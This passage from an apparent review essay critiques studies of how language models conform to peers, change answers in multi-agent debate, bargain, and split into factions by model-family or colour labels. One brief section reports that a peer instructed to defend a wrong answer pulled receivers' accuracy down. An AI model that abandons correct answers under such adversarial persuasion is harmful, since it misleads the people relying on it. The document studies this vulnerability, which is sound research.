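Soffer and colleagues used this filter with a single attempt at each question, so their description of every question that passed as one the model "demonstrably solved on its own" is too strong. On one of their tasks, a text version of Asch's line matching with three options, models of up to 4 billion parameters scored 48 per cent. By the formula above, more than half of those right answers could be guesses.

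A weak model can also look resistant. Soffer and colleagues spread the correct answers evenly over the option letters, so a model that always chose A would get a third of the line questions right. It would pass the filter on those and keep choosing A whatever its peers said. It therefore helps that their appendix reports conformity alongside solvability, the share of questions a model got right before seeing any peer. Low conformity suggests resistance when solvability is high, but when solvability is low, it may only mean that the model could barely do the task.

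The appendix covers 12 models on nine tasks, or 108 combinations, each with seven peers who all give the same wrong answer and a receiver that must answer without reasoning. Conformity exceeded 32 per cent in 14 combinations. Median solvability in those was 48.5 per cent, against 69.0 per cent in the rest. Soffer and colleagues also ranked the tasks for each model by how hard the other eleven found them, which avoids judging difficulty by the model's own results. Conformity tended to be higher on the harder tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.48. (A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well two orderings agree.)

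There is little evidence that weaker models conform more, although models do seem to conform more on harder tasks. Soffer and colleagues conclude that larger models conform less because they solve more of the tasks. Across the 12 models, however, conformity had a rank correlation of −0.47 with size and −0.45 with solvability, and either could be due to chance. Size and solvability also correlate at 0.95, so their effects are hard to separate in this sample. When models were compared on the same task, the more able ones did not conform less. The average correlation was +0.15, which could also be due to chance.

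When the models reasoned before answering, conformity fell from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent, and more able models conformed less on a given task, with an average correlation of −0.42 between ability and conformity.

### Crossing the argument with the group

Before any debate began, Li and colleagues tried to measure how readily a model would change its answer. They asked each question again with a counterargument for another answer, at four strengths from weak to very strong. Half of the prompts also included a statement that most or two thirds of the other experts in the discussion had chosen that answer. The flip rate is the share of the eight prompts per question that changed the model's answer.

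Li and colleagues then compared flip rates with outcomes in real debates on MMLU-Pro, using 14 models from seven families. The families with higher flip rates also lost more of their correct majorities, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But inaccuracy alone correlated with these losses nearly as strongly, at 0.82. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation with flip rate was 0.77, and with only seven families, chance would produce one that large about 9 per cent of the time. They therefore don't claim that the flip rate predicts these losses independently of capability.

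A less accurate model is sometimes harder to sway. Qwen3-4B was less accurate than Llama 3.1 8B (45.3 against 50.7 per cent), yet it had the lower flip rate and lost a smaller share of its correct majorities (5.11 against 8.46 per cent).

The sentence about other experts tended to make 21 of the 22 models tested on a shared set of questions switch answers more often. But the size of this increase had almost no correlation with lost majorities (−0.07 across families). The models that did badly in debate were the ones that changed their answers under any challenge, and models that were especially swayed by groups did no worse than others.

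The eight prompts don't separate the causes as cleanly as the design suggests. In the version for locally run models, the speaker admits to not being very sure when giving the weak argument. In the strongest argument, the speaker claims that the receiver's reasoning contains a fundamental error but doesn't identify one. The arguments therefore differ mainly in how confident the speaker sounds, and hardly in quality. The sentence about the group also combines two cues, the number of people and the title "experts".

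The design also makes harm look more common than correction. When the receiver starts out wrong, only the strongest prompt proposes the right answer, while the other three push a randomly chosen wrong one. This explains much of the gap in Phi-4-mini's results: it ended up wrong after 35.6 per cent of the prompts when it had started right, and right after 9.2 per cent when it had started wrong.

### Does susceptibility fall with size?

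Hu and Qu tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, which allows a comparison within one model family. All the rates below are for questions the model answered correctly at first, measured after it was shown six lines asserting a wrong answer.

| Harmful revision | No source | Numbered persons | Panel of expert professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 62.1% | 42.6% | 63.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 73.3% | 61.3% | 88.3% |
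| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8% | 60.9% | 95.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.1% | 51.2% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.6% | 77.8% | 98.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.0% | 48.5% | 63.0% |

In the Qwen family, the larger models gave up right answers at a higher rate, both with no source and with the expert panel. Lucky guesses can't easily explain this, because they should inflate the smallest model's rate. The smallest model did respond to the lines, since its rate fell from 62.1 to 3.8 per cent when three of the six backed the right answer. With numbered persons, though, the rise stopped at 3 billion parameters. Size doesn't predict the rate across families, since Gemma, the largest model, had the lowest rate of all six models both with no source and with the expert panel.

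Weng and colleagues found the reverse in the older Qwen2 family, where, according to Soffer and colleagues, independence from peers rose from 19.6 per cent at 7 billion parameters to 57.6 per cent at 72 billion. The two studies cover different sizes, so susceptibility might rise with size among small models and fall among large ones, but they also differ in models, tasks and prompts. Models of similar size can also differ widely. In Soffer and colleagues' study, Llama-3.2-3B conformed in 40.8 per cent of cases, while no other model, including the similarly small Gemma 3 4B, exceeded 16.9 per cent.

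Size made a clearer difference in the study when one of the seven peers gave the right answer. All four models with at least 27 billion parameters then conformed slightly less than before, while five of the eight smaller ones conformed more. The small and medium models mostly kept the wrong answer until its supporters had lost their majority or were close to losing it.

Experiments can avoid the problem of accuracy by using questions with no right answer. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) put 20 agents in discussions of policies such as a return to the office, and told 16 of them that they privately opposed the policy but wanted to fit in. YS measured conformity as the share of these 16 whose public statements were neutral or supportive. Across eight models, this share ranged from 64 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 94 per cent for Kimi-K2.7, and its rank correlation with capability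 was only 0.07.

That is weak evidence that capability doesn't matter. With only eight models, the true correlation could be strongly positive or strongly negative, and YS doesn't explain how the capability ranking was made. The conformity ranking also depends on the prompt. Without the instruction to fit in and the hint that others approved, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 92.1 per cent (second highest) to 52.4 per cent (lowest), while DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 79.0 per cent (second lowest) to 89.3 per cent (second highest). A model that keeps quiet about an assigned opinion may also be playing its part well, which is different from giving up a correct answer.

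### Trends within one provider

In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) used the newest models to study whether agents communicate at all. They had five copies of a model predict the outputs of hidden mathematical functions. Each copy could test only a few inputs per function. The prompt mentioned a shared message board but didn't tell the agents to use it. Eichhorn and colleagues measured ability by the models' scores on the same task without a board.

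Among OpenAI's four models, the more capable ones posted more messages. GPT-6 Luna posted none per run, GPT-5.6 Terra about 7, GPT-6.1 Sol 28 and GPT-6 Astra 35. Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 posted none. Gemini 4 Argon posted about 29 per run, while Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash posted about 5 each, though they scored only slightly lower than Gemini 4 Argon when working alone.

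Four models would fall in perfect order by chance one time in 24. Even if the trend is real, it can't be attributed to ability, because models from one provider also differ in training data, fine-tuning and release date. OpenAI may have trained its stronger models in ways that encourage messaging. Comparing several providers shows that models of similar ability behave very differently, but it doesn't isolate the effect of ability. Posting also doesn't show that an agent was swayed, and Eichhorn and colleagues didn't record whether agents used what they read.

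The experiments did vary how much each agent could find out alone, which comes closer to isolating uncertainty. Terra and Fable posted more when they had fewer tests. Sol and Astra posted most with 8 or 16 tests per function, and less with 4 or 32. At full overlap, when all five agents had the same functions, 46 per cent of Sol agents read a peer's message when they had 4 tests per function, 80 per cent when they had 16 and 46 per cent when they had 32. So Sol agents didn't consult their peers most when they had the least information. But all five agents always had the same number of tests, so an agent with little information also had peers with little to offer. Giving one agent fewer tests than the rest would separate the effect of its own uncertainty from the effect of how much its peers know.

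An experimenter can separate ability from training by varying the ability of a single model. Li and colleagues did this with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort. Raising the effort from low to medium increased the accuracy of the initial majority from 69.20 to 74.55 per cent. The share of correct majorities that debate turned wrong fell from 3.1 to 2.2 per cent, and the share of wrong majorities that it corrected fell from 16.0 to 12.2 per cent. The stronger version was harder to sway in both directions, even though its training was the same. But more effort could also change how carefully the model reads its peers, so a cleaner test would keep the first answers fixed and vary the effort only when the model reads its peers' messages.

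## What does a real gap in ability do when two models interact?

In the test with gpt-oss-20b, every agent's ability changed at once. An experimenter can also keep the receiver the same and replace its peer with a stronger one. If the receiver then improves more than it did with the weaker peer, the peer's ability may be the cause, as long as the receiver wouldn't have improved anyway and doesn't know which model it is hearing from.

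*Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this design. It reports debates, mostly on mathematics, between ten models released in 2024 and 2025, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4.1.

### Matched panels

For each pair of models, Nilayam and colleagues ran three debates on the same questions: one among three copies of the receiver, one among three copies of the peer, and one among two receivers and a peer. All the agents answer alone before the debate starts. Each then reads the full responses of the other two and answers again, for four rounds. The main results come from the first exchange, before the effects of earlier changes can build up. They rest on three quantities:

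peer's advantage = accuracy of three peers − accuracy of three receivers, both before the exchange

reception = P(receiver right after the exchange | receiver wrong and peer right before it)

controlled gain = change in the receivers' accuracy with the peer − change in accuracy among three receivers

The subtraction in the last line isolates the effect of replacing one copy with a different model, which matters because models fix many errors without a different peer. GPT-4.1 corrected 26.6 per cent of its wrong answers in a panel of three copies of itself, and 41.8 per cent when Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced one of them. The all-receiver panel isn't quite a re-ask control, because its members read one another's answers.

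In Nilayam and colleagues' worked example, the receiver is Qwen2.5-7B and the peer is Gemma-3-12B. On 262 hard competition problems, each run three times, Qwen was right 58.7 per cent of the time and Gemma 67.8 per cent, a 9.1-point advantage for Gemma. When Qwen began wrong and Gemma began right, Qwen ended up right 62.2 per cent of the time. The controlled gain was 7.89 points.

In 16.5 per cent of cases the receiver was wrong and the peer right. Receivers corrected 62.2 per cent of those answers, which added about 10.2 points. In another 7.5 per cent the receiver was right and the peer wrong. Receivers gave up 31.4 per cent of those right answers and lost about 2.4 points, leaving a net gain of 7.9. Three copies of Qwen on their own had a net change of almost exactly zero, so in this case nothing had to be subtracted from that gain.

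### The same receiver with a stronger peer

Nilayam and colleagues then replaced Gemma with GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI, and left everything else alone.

| Qwen2.5-7B as the receiver | Gemma-3-12B as peer | GPT-OSS-120B as peer |
|---|---|---|
| Peer's accuracy alone | 67.8% | 80.2% |
| Peer's advantage | 9.1 points | 21.5 points |
| Cases where only the peer was right | 16.5% | 25.2% |
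| Reception | 62.2% | 60.4% |
| Cases where only the receiver was right | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| Right answers given up in those cases | 31.4% | 31.2% |
| Controlled gain | 7.89 points | 16.92 points |

The gain more than doubled, yet Qwen responded to the two peers in nearly the same way. It adopted a right answer about 60 per cent of the time and a wrong one about 31 per cent of the time. GPT-OSS-120B helped more because it was right more often, and there is no sign that Qwen accepted its answers more readily. But the evidence for equal treatment is imprecise. The confidence interval for the difference in reception runs from 13 points lower to 10 points higher with GPT-OSS-120B, and the 31.2 per cent figure rests on only about 32 cases.

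An expert label probably didn't produce Qwen's gain. Nilayam and colleagues report that each agent received the other two agents' complete responses and a request to answer the problem again. They mention no model names in the prompts, although they don't say that they withheld them. A receiver might still respond to a fluent or confident style, and they acknowledge that changing the peer also changed its identity and manner of arguing.

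Headcount is also an unlikely explanation. Copies of one model at temperature 0 tend to give the same answer. In one control panel, for example, three copies of Gemma-3-12B were right on exactly the same problems before they debated. A dissenting peer therefore usually faced two receivers that agreed with each other, but when the peer was right, the receivers still switched to its answer most of the time.

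The remaining explanation is the content of the message, which includes both the answer and the reasons. Receivers might have checked the peer's reasoning and found it sound. Or they might have been less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones from the start and adopted whatever number they saw, which would also make them follow right peers more often than wrong ones. Nilayam and colleagues did not run the two versions of the debate needed to separate these possibilities, one that passes on only the final answers and one that passes on only the reasoning.

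They checked whether receivers prefer their own family by pairing Qwen2.5-7B with a larger relative, Qwen2.5-72B. The advantage was 7.1 points, reception was 52.2 per cent and the gain was 3.4 points. If anything, Qwen2.5-7B took up fewer right answers from its relative than from Gemma, but the interval for reception runs from 38.5 to 65.8 per cent and easily includes Gemma's figure.

The largest effect came from the pair with the widest gap, Llama 3.1 70B with GPT-OSS-120B as its peer. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) followed this pair round by round in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*. When Llama interacted only with copies of itself, its score fell from 44.3 to 42.0 per cent after one exchange. With the stronger peer, its score rose from 43.8 to 69.8 per cent after the first exchange, when the receivers first saw the peer's work, and reached only 71.1 per cent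 after three more rounds.

The same influence can also make receivers do worse. When Nilayam and colleagues instructed the peer to defend a wrong answer, receivers ended the first exchange an average of 3.06 points below the all-receiver panels.

A system builder with access to the stronger model could also skip the debate and ask that model directly. In the five pairs that Nilayam and colleagues examined for this, the panel's majority was never more accurate than the peer's best result inside the panel. Across nine pairs with a stronger peer, a full debate used 41 to 87 times as many tokens as a single answer from that peer. Even the debate's best round, chosen after the results were known, beat the single answer in only three of the nine pairs.

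### A weaker peer, and the same pair in reverse

Three of the pairs also ran in reverse, so that the stronger model became the receiver.

| | Weaker model receives: reception | Weaker model receives: gain | Stronger model receives: reception | Stronger model receives: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, hard maths | 62.2% | +7.9 | 14.7% | +1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, hard maths | 83.3% | +4.8 | 32.5% | −0.1 |
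| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, school maths | 78.5% | +3.6 | 36.9% | +0.6 |

In each pair, the weaker model gained several points and the stronger one gained almost nothing. (Gemini was 3.5 points more accurate than GPT-4.1.) Reception was also much lower for the stronger models. They could be less likely to change their answers in general, but it could also be that the questions they get wrong tend to be the hardest ones, where a weaker peer's right answer may be a lucky guess backed by poor reasoning.

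Reception also changed with the task, so it isn't a fixed trait of the receiver. On 300 questions from MuSiQue, which require chaining several facts together and have no answer options, Qwen trailed Gemma by 10.78 points. Yet Gemma took up Qwen's right answers 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 14.7 per cent in maths. The interval around the 62.5 per cent figure is wide, from 47 to 78 per cent, because only 64 cases qualified.

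Gemma's high reception improved its MuSiQue score very little. The controlled gain was 1.17 points, with an interval from −2.61 to 4.95. Only Qwen was right in 10.7 per cent of cases, and Gemma gained about 6.7 points by adopting its correct answers. Only Gemma was right in 21.8 per cent of cases, and it lost about 5.2 points by abandoning 23.7 per cent of those answers. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out. If Gemma had followed Qwen's wrong answers as readily as its right ones, it would have lost about 13.6 points on the cases where only Gemma was right, and its overall score would have fallen well below where it started.

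### Is the gain just advantage times reception?

Nilayam and colleagues propose that the gain is roughly proportional to the peer's advantage multiplied by reception, where the advantage counts as zero when the peer is no better than the receiver. Across nine combinations of receiver, peer and task, this product accounts for 99.5 per cent of the variation in gains (R-squared), while the advantage alone accounts for 77.6 per cent.

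Part of this close fit follows from the definitions. The peer's advantage is the share of questions that only the peer gets right, minus the share that only the receiver gets right. If the receiver is rarely the only one to get a question right, the advantage nearly equals the share that only the peer gets right. Multiplying that share by reception gives the share of answers that the receivers corrected, which makes up most of the gain. The formula's prediction is therefore close to a count of those corrections. Nilayam and colleagues describe the fit as "partly structurally induced". Reception and gain also come from the same revised answers.

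The nine directions aren't independent either. Six of them use the same 262 maths problems, and GPT-OSS-120B is the peer in three.

Reception's contribution depends almost entirely on one direction, in which Llama 3.2 1B received from Gemma 2 2B on just 100 problems, run once. The peer had a large advantage of 23.3 points, but reception was only 17.9 per cent, measured on 56 cases, and the gain was 5 points. When Nilayam and colleagues left this direction out, the advantage alone reached an R-squared of 0.9925, against 0.9951 for the product. It is plausible that a very weak model can't use a better one's work, but this result is limited evidence for it.

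The two directions with Qwen2.5-7B offer a better test, since Nilayam and colleagues didn't use them to fit the formula. Using reception as measured with Gemma, the formula predicted a gain of 15.14 points with GPT-OSS-120B, and the actual gain was 16.92. In the other direction it predicted 6.59 points, and the actual gain was 7.89. These predictions are decent, but reception was almost the same with both peers, so they mainly confirm that a bigger advantage brings a bigger gain. Testing reception would require two peers with equal advantages and very different reception. The Qwen2.5-72B control comes closest. The fitted formula would predict a gain of about 4.6 points there (a calculation that Nilayam and colleagues don't report), and the actual gain was 3.4.

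So the advantage matters a great deal in these panels. The exact formula is more a summary of the results than a general law, and nobody has tested it with a stronger peer outside mathematics.

### When a weaker member seems to drag the group down

Earlier results seem less encouraging. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) reported that adding a weaker model to a debate can make the group do worse than it would have without debating. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in groups of three, on 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, and compared the majority vote before and after two rounds of debate. The prompt referred to the peers only as "other agents", so model names can't explain the results.

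Wynn and colleagues also ran groups made up of a single model. They didn't subtract those results from the mixed-group results, but their figures make this possible. The table gives the change in the majority vote, in percentage points.

| Group | CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Llama | −4.4 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| Two Llama and one Mistral | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |
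| Two Llama and one GPT-4o-mini | −1.8 | +3.0 | +4.4 |
| Three GPT-4o-mini | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini and one Mistral | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |

After debate, two Llamas with a Mistral lost about 8 points on MMLU, but three Llamas lost nearly 4 with no weaker model present. On all three benchmarks, roughly half of the mixed group's loss also occurred without the weaker model. Subtracting the all-Llama loss can even reverse the apparent effect of a partner. Two Llamas with GPT-4o-mini lost 1.8 points on CommonsenseQA, but three Llamas lost 4.4, so replacing one Llama with the stronger model reduced the loss.

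For GPT-4o-mini, the extra loss from Mistral was between 0.8 and 2.8 points. The standard errors on the individual scores are about 1 to 3 points, so this could easily be chance. These differences also aren't controlled gains in the strict sense, because the group vote includes the weaker member's answer, so a group's score can fall without any receiver changing its answer.

Wynn and colleagues also counted individual answer changes and found more from right to wrong than from wrong to right. They had no re-ask control for these counts. An accurate model also starts with more right answers than wrong ones, so harmful changes can outnumber helpful ones even if each wrong answer is more likely to change than each right one.

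Some harm to Llama remains after the subtraction, whereas weaker peers did almost no net harm in the panels of Nilayam and colleagues. The size of the gap may explain the difference. Mistral trailed Llama by about 22 points on MMLU and 42 on GSM8K, while no peer in the matched panels trailed its receiver by more than 11. A peer that is far behind gives few correct answers that the receiver lacks and many wrong ones that could mislead it. If the size of the gap is the reason, the formula is wrong to assign zero effect to peers with large deficits.

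In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) had agents solve logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. On puzzles with eight characters, when GPT-5 mini gave high-quality reasoning, its teammates reached the right answer 80 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini did so. Wu and colleagues call this a "strong model paradox" and suggest that weaker models can't recognise good reasoning.

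The two models had different teammates, though. GPT-5 mini was teamed with Qwen-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had medium and low accuracy in the solo tests. GPT-4.1 mini was teamed with Qwen-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the strongest models in the study. Better teammates will end up right more often whoever advises them, and the rate, unlike reception, doesn't appear to be limited to teammates who started wrong. Wu and colleagues also had another model, DeepSeek-R1, grade the reasoning, and they didn't subtract results from a matched panel of receivers. Their prompts gave each agent's name, but they don't say whether those names revealed the model.

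To test the suggestion properly, an experimenter would show the same teammates good reasoning from each of the two models on the same puzzles. The paradox might still appear, since a strong model could skip steps that a weak one needs, but we can't tell from the 80 and 93 per cent figures whether it would.

### Bargaining, where the seat matters too

Models in a negotiation have different goals, unlike models debating a maths problem. Each also has a role, such as buyer or seller, and one role may be easier to play than the other. A single match between two models therefore can't show whether one did better because of its ability or its role.

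In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had models bargain over a supply contract. The seller makes a product for 30 dollars a unit, and the buyer resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. They take turns proposing a quantity and a payment for up to ten rounds. Liang and Xu examined how the models divided the joint profit. They paired GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5 mini, running 240 negotiations with GPT-5.2 as the buyer and 240 with it as the seller, and compared these with negotiations in which each model faced a copy of itself.

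| Buyer's share of the joint profit | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5 mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 buys | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5 mini buys | 35.2% | 41.9% |

GPT-5.2, the stronger model, did better than GPT-5 mini as both buyer and seller. It got a larger share as buyer against either seller, and conceded less as seller against either buyer. When each model sold to the other, GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931, compared with $680 for GPT-5 mini, and held out 0.43 rounds longer.

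If Liang and Xu had tested only one assignment of buyer and seller, they could not have separated the gap in ability from the effect of the role. GPT-5.2, the stronger model, takes 64.8 per cent of the profit when it sells to GPT-5 mini, a lead of almost 30 points. When it buys instead, it takes 52.3 per cent, a lead of less than 5. Averaging the two gives GPT-5.2 about 58.6 per cent, or 8.6 points more than an even split. Its share is about 6.3 points above that average when it sells and 6.3 points below when it buys, because selling was the better position in this pair.

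The value of the seat changes with the models, so it can't be measured once and subtracted everywhere. When Liang and Xu also paired the top models of three providers, again in both seatings, the buyers did better.

| Average share against the other two | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.7% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | about 60% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.7% | 43.3% |

Qwen3-Max was a better buyer than GPT-5.2 and a much worse seller. When Qwen3-Max bought from GPT-5.2, it took about 59 per cent of the profit, a figure calculated from the results of the separate pairings. An experimenter who tested only that assignment of roles would have concluded that Qwen3-Max was the stronger negotiator. When GPT-5.2 bought from Qwen3-Max, GPT-5.2 took 66.4 per cent.

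General capability doesn't explain this ranking, since all three models are their providers' flagships. In deals with copies of themselves, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5.2 achieved almost the same share of the greatest possible joint profit, 98.7 and 98.2 per cent. But they divided it very differently, with Qwen3-Max buyers taking 91.4 per cent. Qwen3-Max seems to have a habit of conceding as a seller, though Liang and Xu don't claim to know where in training it came from. Within one provider's range, the more capable model won more, but between providers, habits like this could outweigh capability.

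The prompt told each agent how much each side would lose from a delay. In games between copies of the same model, this patience setting accounted for 90 per cent of the explained variation in the buyer's share, compared with 8 per cent for model tier. If Liang and Xu had given the stronger and weaker models different patience settings, that difference alone could have decided the result.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models, from GPT-3.5 to o3, each play both buyer and seller against every opponent. They negotiated the price of a car, a house or an electronic device. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

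The asymmetry also appears against a strong opponent, so it probably isn't just a result of GPT-3.5 giving every buyer the same large discount. When DeepSeek-R1 bargained with itself, the discount was 6.1 per cent. Weaker buyers got discounts of 3.0 to 5.1 per cent from it, and weaker sellers conceded 11.3 to 17.4 per cent to it. As a result, weak sellers took in an average of 9.5 per cent less, while weak buyers overpaid by about 2 per cent.

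The scale accounts for some of this. Bargaining usually starts from the retail price, so a very weak buyer facing DeepSeek-R1 will mostly just miss the 6.1 per cent discount that a good one would have got. A very weak seller can drop to the wholesale cost or below. Zhu and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models got better deals both as buyers and as sellers, so the buyer's ability does have some effect.

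The seller's model also mattered more in the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini negotiations. Changing the seller moved the buyer's share by 10.6 points on average, and changing the buyer moved it by 6.6. Private information probably doesn't explain the shared pattern, since the seller had it in one study and the buyer had it in the other. Making the first offer may also give one side an advantage. Zhu and colleagues couldn't test this because the buyer always opened in their study. Liang and Xu let each side open half the time, and in games between copies of the same model, the buyer's share was 54.1 per cent when it opened and 52.8 per cent when it didn't.

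## Do agents respond to a peer's ability or to its label?

Nilayam and colleagues found that receivers improved with a stronger peer even though the receivers' prompts apparently showed no model names. A peer's ability can therefore affect a receiver through the text the peer writes, but the peer's name might still have its own effect. An experimenter can test for this by swapping labels, that is, changing only the name the receiver sees while keeping the peer and its text the same.

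A scripted peer's text stays the same under every name. In a live group, agents that see different names soon write different messages, so swapping labels there measures the combined effect of the names and the changes they cause in what the agents say.

### Factions that follow the announced family

Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, swapped labels in live groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents. Each group mixed three to five families of open-weight models: Gemma 4 (26B), gpt-oss (20B), Nemotron 3 Nano (30B), Qwen3.6 (35B) and GLM-4.7-Flash. The groups played two games, which all members won or lost together. In Leader Election, they had 20 rounds to give one agent at least three quarters of the votes. In Exclusion, they voted each round on which agent to remove. Removal took about two thirds of the votes, and the group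 won if it shrank to the size of its smallest family in time. In every round, each agent voted and sent its vote and a short message to two peers of its choice.

In the unlabelled condition, the prompt referred to the receiver only as "an agent". In the labelled condition, it gave the receiver's model family and listed a family beside each peer. In the mislabelled condition, it gave every agent a false family. In the colour conditions, Del Giudice and colleagues replaced the family names with words such as "teal" and "coral", which they either matched to the real families or shuffled.

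To see whether a group had split, they drew a network of its agents. The link from one agent to another grew stronger each time the second agent's next vote matched the one the first had just sent it. A standard algorithm then sorted the agents into communities, with strong links within communities and weak links between them. Finally, they compared the communities with the labels using adjusted mutual information, which measures how much can be inferred about an agent's label from its community. The score is scaled so that unrelated groupings get about 0 and identical ones get 1.

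| Names shown | Communities compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | True family | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| True families | True family | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.76 |
| False families | Announced family | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.69 |
| False families | True family | 0.04 to 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.29 |
| Shuffled colours | Colour | 0.18 to 0.31 | 0.72 to 0.95 |

(Each range covers three group sizes, with families of equal and unequal size.)

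The groups split along whatever names they saw, and barely split when they saw none. In Exclusion, meaningless colour names divided them more sharply than model family names did.

The network doesn't show that agents found peers with their own label more convincing. A link can grow only when one agent writes to another, so communities would also appear if agents just preferred to write to peers with the same label. Candidates in the games differed only in number and label, so agents may have used a shared label as a convenient way to choose one. Del Giudice and colleagues describe the games as having no stakes, but agents read in the Leader Election prompt that the winner will be the group's only direct channel to humans, so they might think it matters which family wins.

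The labels made the groups worse at the games. Success averaged 96 per cent without labels, 81 per cent with true labels and 86 per cent with false family names. These averages leave out the 25-agent Exclusion groups, which nearly always failed, and the last one is calculated from the published figures. In Leader Election with nine agents, success fell only from 100 to 96 per cent, but in Exclusion with twelve agents it fell from 82.5 to 50 per cent. On average, labelled groups also needed 30 per cent more rounds and 55 per cent more tokens.

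Groups also did worse on questions with right answers. Del Giudice and colleagues had groups elect a leader whose answer to a GPQA-Diamond question counted as the group's. With true family names, the share of questions answered correctly fell from 81.8 to 75.0 per cent in groups of nine agents and from 72.2 to 64.1 per cent in groups of twelve. A group also failed if it elected nobody, so these figures don't show how many agents changed a right answer.

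### Does the true family still matter?

In Leader Election, the communities matched the announced families less closely when the labels were false. The score fell from 0.53 to 0.35 in groups of nine with equal families, and also fell in the other five comparisons. So something about the true family seems to reinforce a true label.

The result is unlikely to be due mainly to agents noticing that their labels were wrong. When Del Giudice and colleagues gave models a false family in the game's own prompt and asked which family they belonged to, 78 per cent of the answers repeated the false name and 11 per cent gave the true one. Shuffling the colours also lowered the score from 0.43 to 0.28 in the same kind of group, even though a colour can't be false.

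Agents might also recognise models from their own family by how they write. To test this, Del Giudice and colleagues measured the probability that each receiver's model assigned to the other agents' messages. Models assigned higher probability to messages from their own family, by up to 0.07 nats per character (a nat is a unit of log-probability), whatever names the prompt showed. The researchers call this gap small, but over a message of 300 characters it could add up to about 20 nats, so a message may contain plenty of information about which family wrote it. Stronger evidence against style is that the gap also appeared in the unlabelled groups, which did not split, so recognising a family's style can't be enough to create factions.

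Style could still strengthen a label that matches it. Alternatively, copies of one model may respond to the same label in the same way and so settle on the same candidate. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and any added effect of the true family varies between games. In Exclusion, false family names lowered the score only slightly, if at all, and shuffling the colours raised it from 0.82 to 0.95 in groups of nine with equal families.

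The effect also depends on which model families take part. In Leader Election, truthfully labelled groups of nine, split equally among families, scored 0.53 with Gemma and 0.27 without it. The factions still followed the announced names when Gemma was left out.

### The same wrong answer from insiders and outsiders

Soffer and colleagues had seven scripted peers all give the same wrong letter and varied only the group labels. Conformity, the share of initially correct answers that receivers changed to that letter, averaged 13.3 per cent when the peers had no group.

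| Groups | Peers from the receiver's group | Peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Receiver's model family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

On average, an out-group label lowered receivers' conformity by 5.6 points, more than the 3.5 points by which an in-group label raised it. The human label was the exception among out-group labels, since conformity fell only from 13.3 to 11.8 per cent, which could be chance. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training to defer to humans may prevent a larger drop, or that the models already assumed the unlabelled participants were human.

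In the family version, the other group was always GPT, so that none of the 12 receivers, which were all Llama, Gemma or Qwen models, would meet its own family as the out-group. But GPT also has a reputation for ability. If the receivers had taken the name as a sign of ability, they should have followed it more, but they followed it less. Its reputation may therefore have hidden part of the out-group effect. However, the name could have other associations, and no receiver had it as its own group, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being an outsider from the effect of being called GPT.

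Blue and Green have no reputation for accuracy, yet the gap between insiders and outsiders was larger with the colours (12.2 points) than with the family names (9.5 points). Swapping the colours changed no rate by more than 0.6 points. A label therefore doesn't need a reputation to have a large effect. The colour results don't explain why receivers discounted GPT in particular. To find out, an experimenter would have to vary the out-group's name, for instance by having Llama models face Qwen and Qwen models face Llama.

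### When one peer is right

Soffer and colleagues then replaced one of the seven wrong peers with an ally, a peer that gives the right answer. In Asch's experiments, a single ally sharply reduced conformity.

| Group of the wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the receiver's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

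An ally from the other group made receivers more likely to follow a wrong majority from their own. Replacing one wrong answer with a Green ally's right answer raised a Blue receiver's conformity to a wrong Blue majority from 16.4 to 22.5 per cent. This would be a sensible use of evidence only if outsiders were right less often than random guessers, so that their support for an answer counted against it. The models had no reason to think that of a Green participant. One possible explanation is that a lone outsider draws attention to the boundary between the groups, which a list of seven Blues does not.

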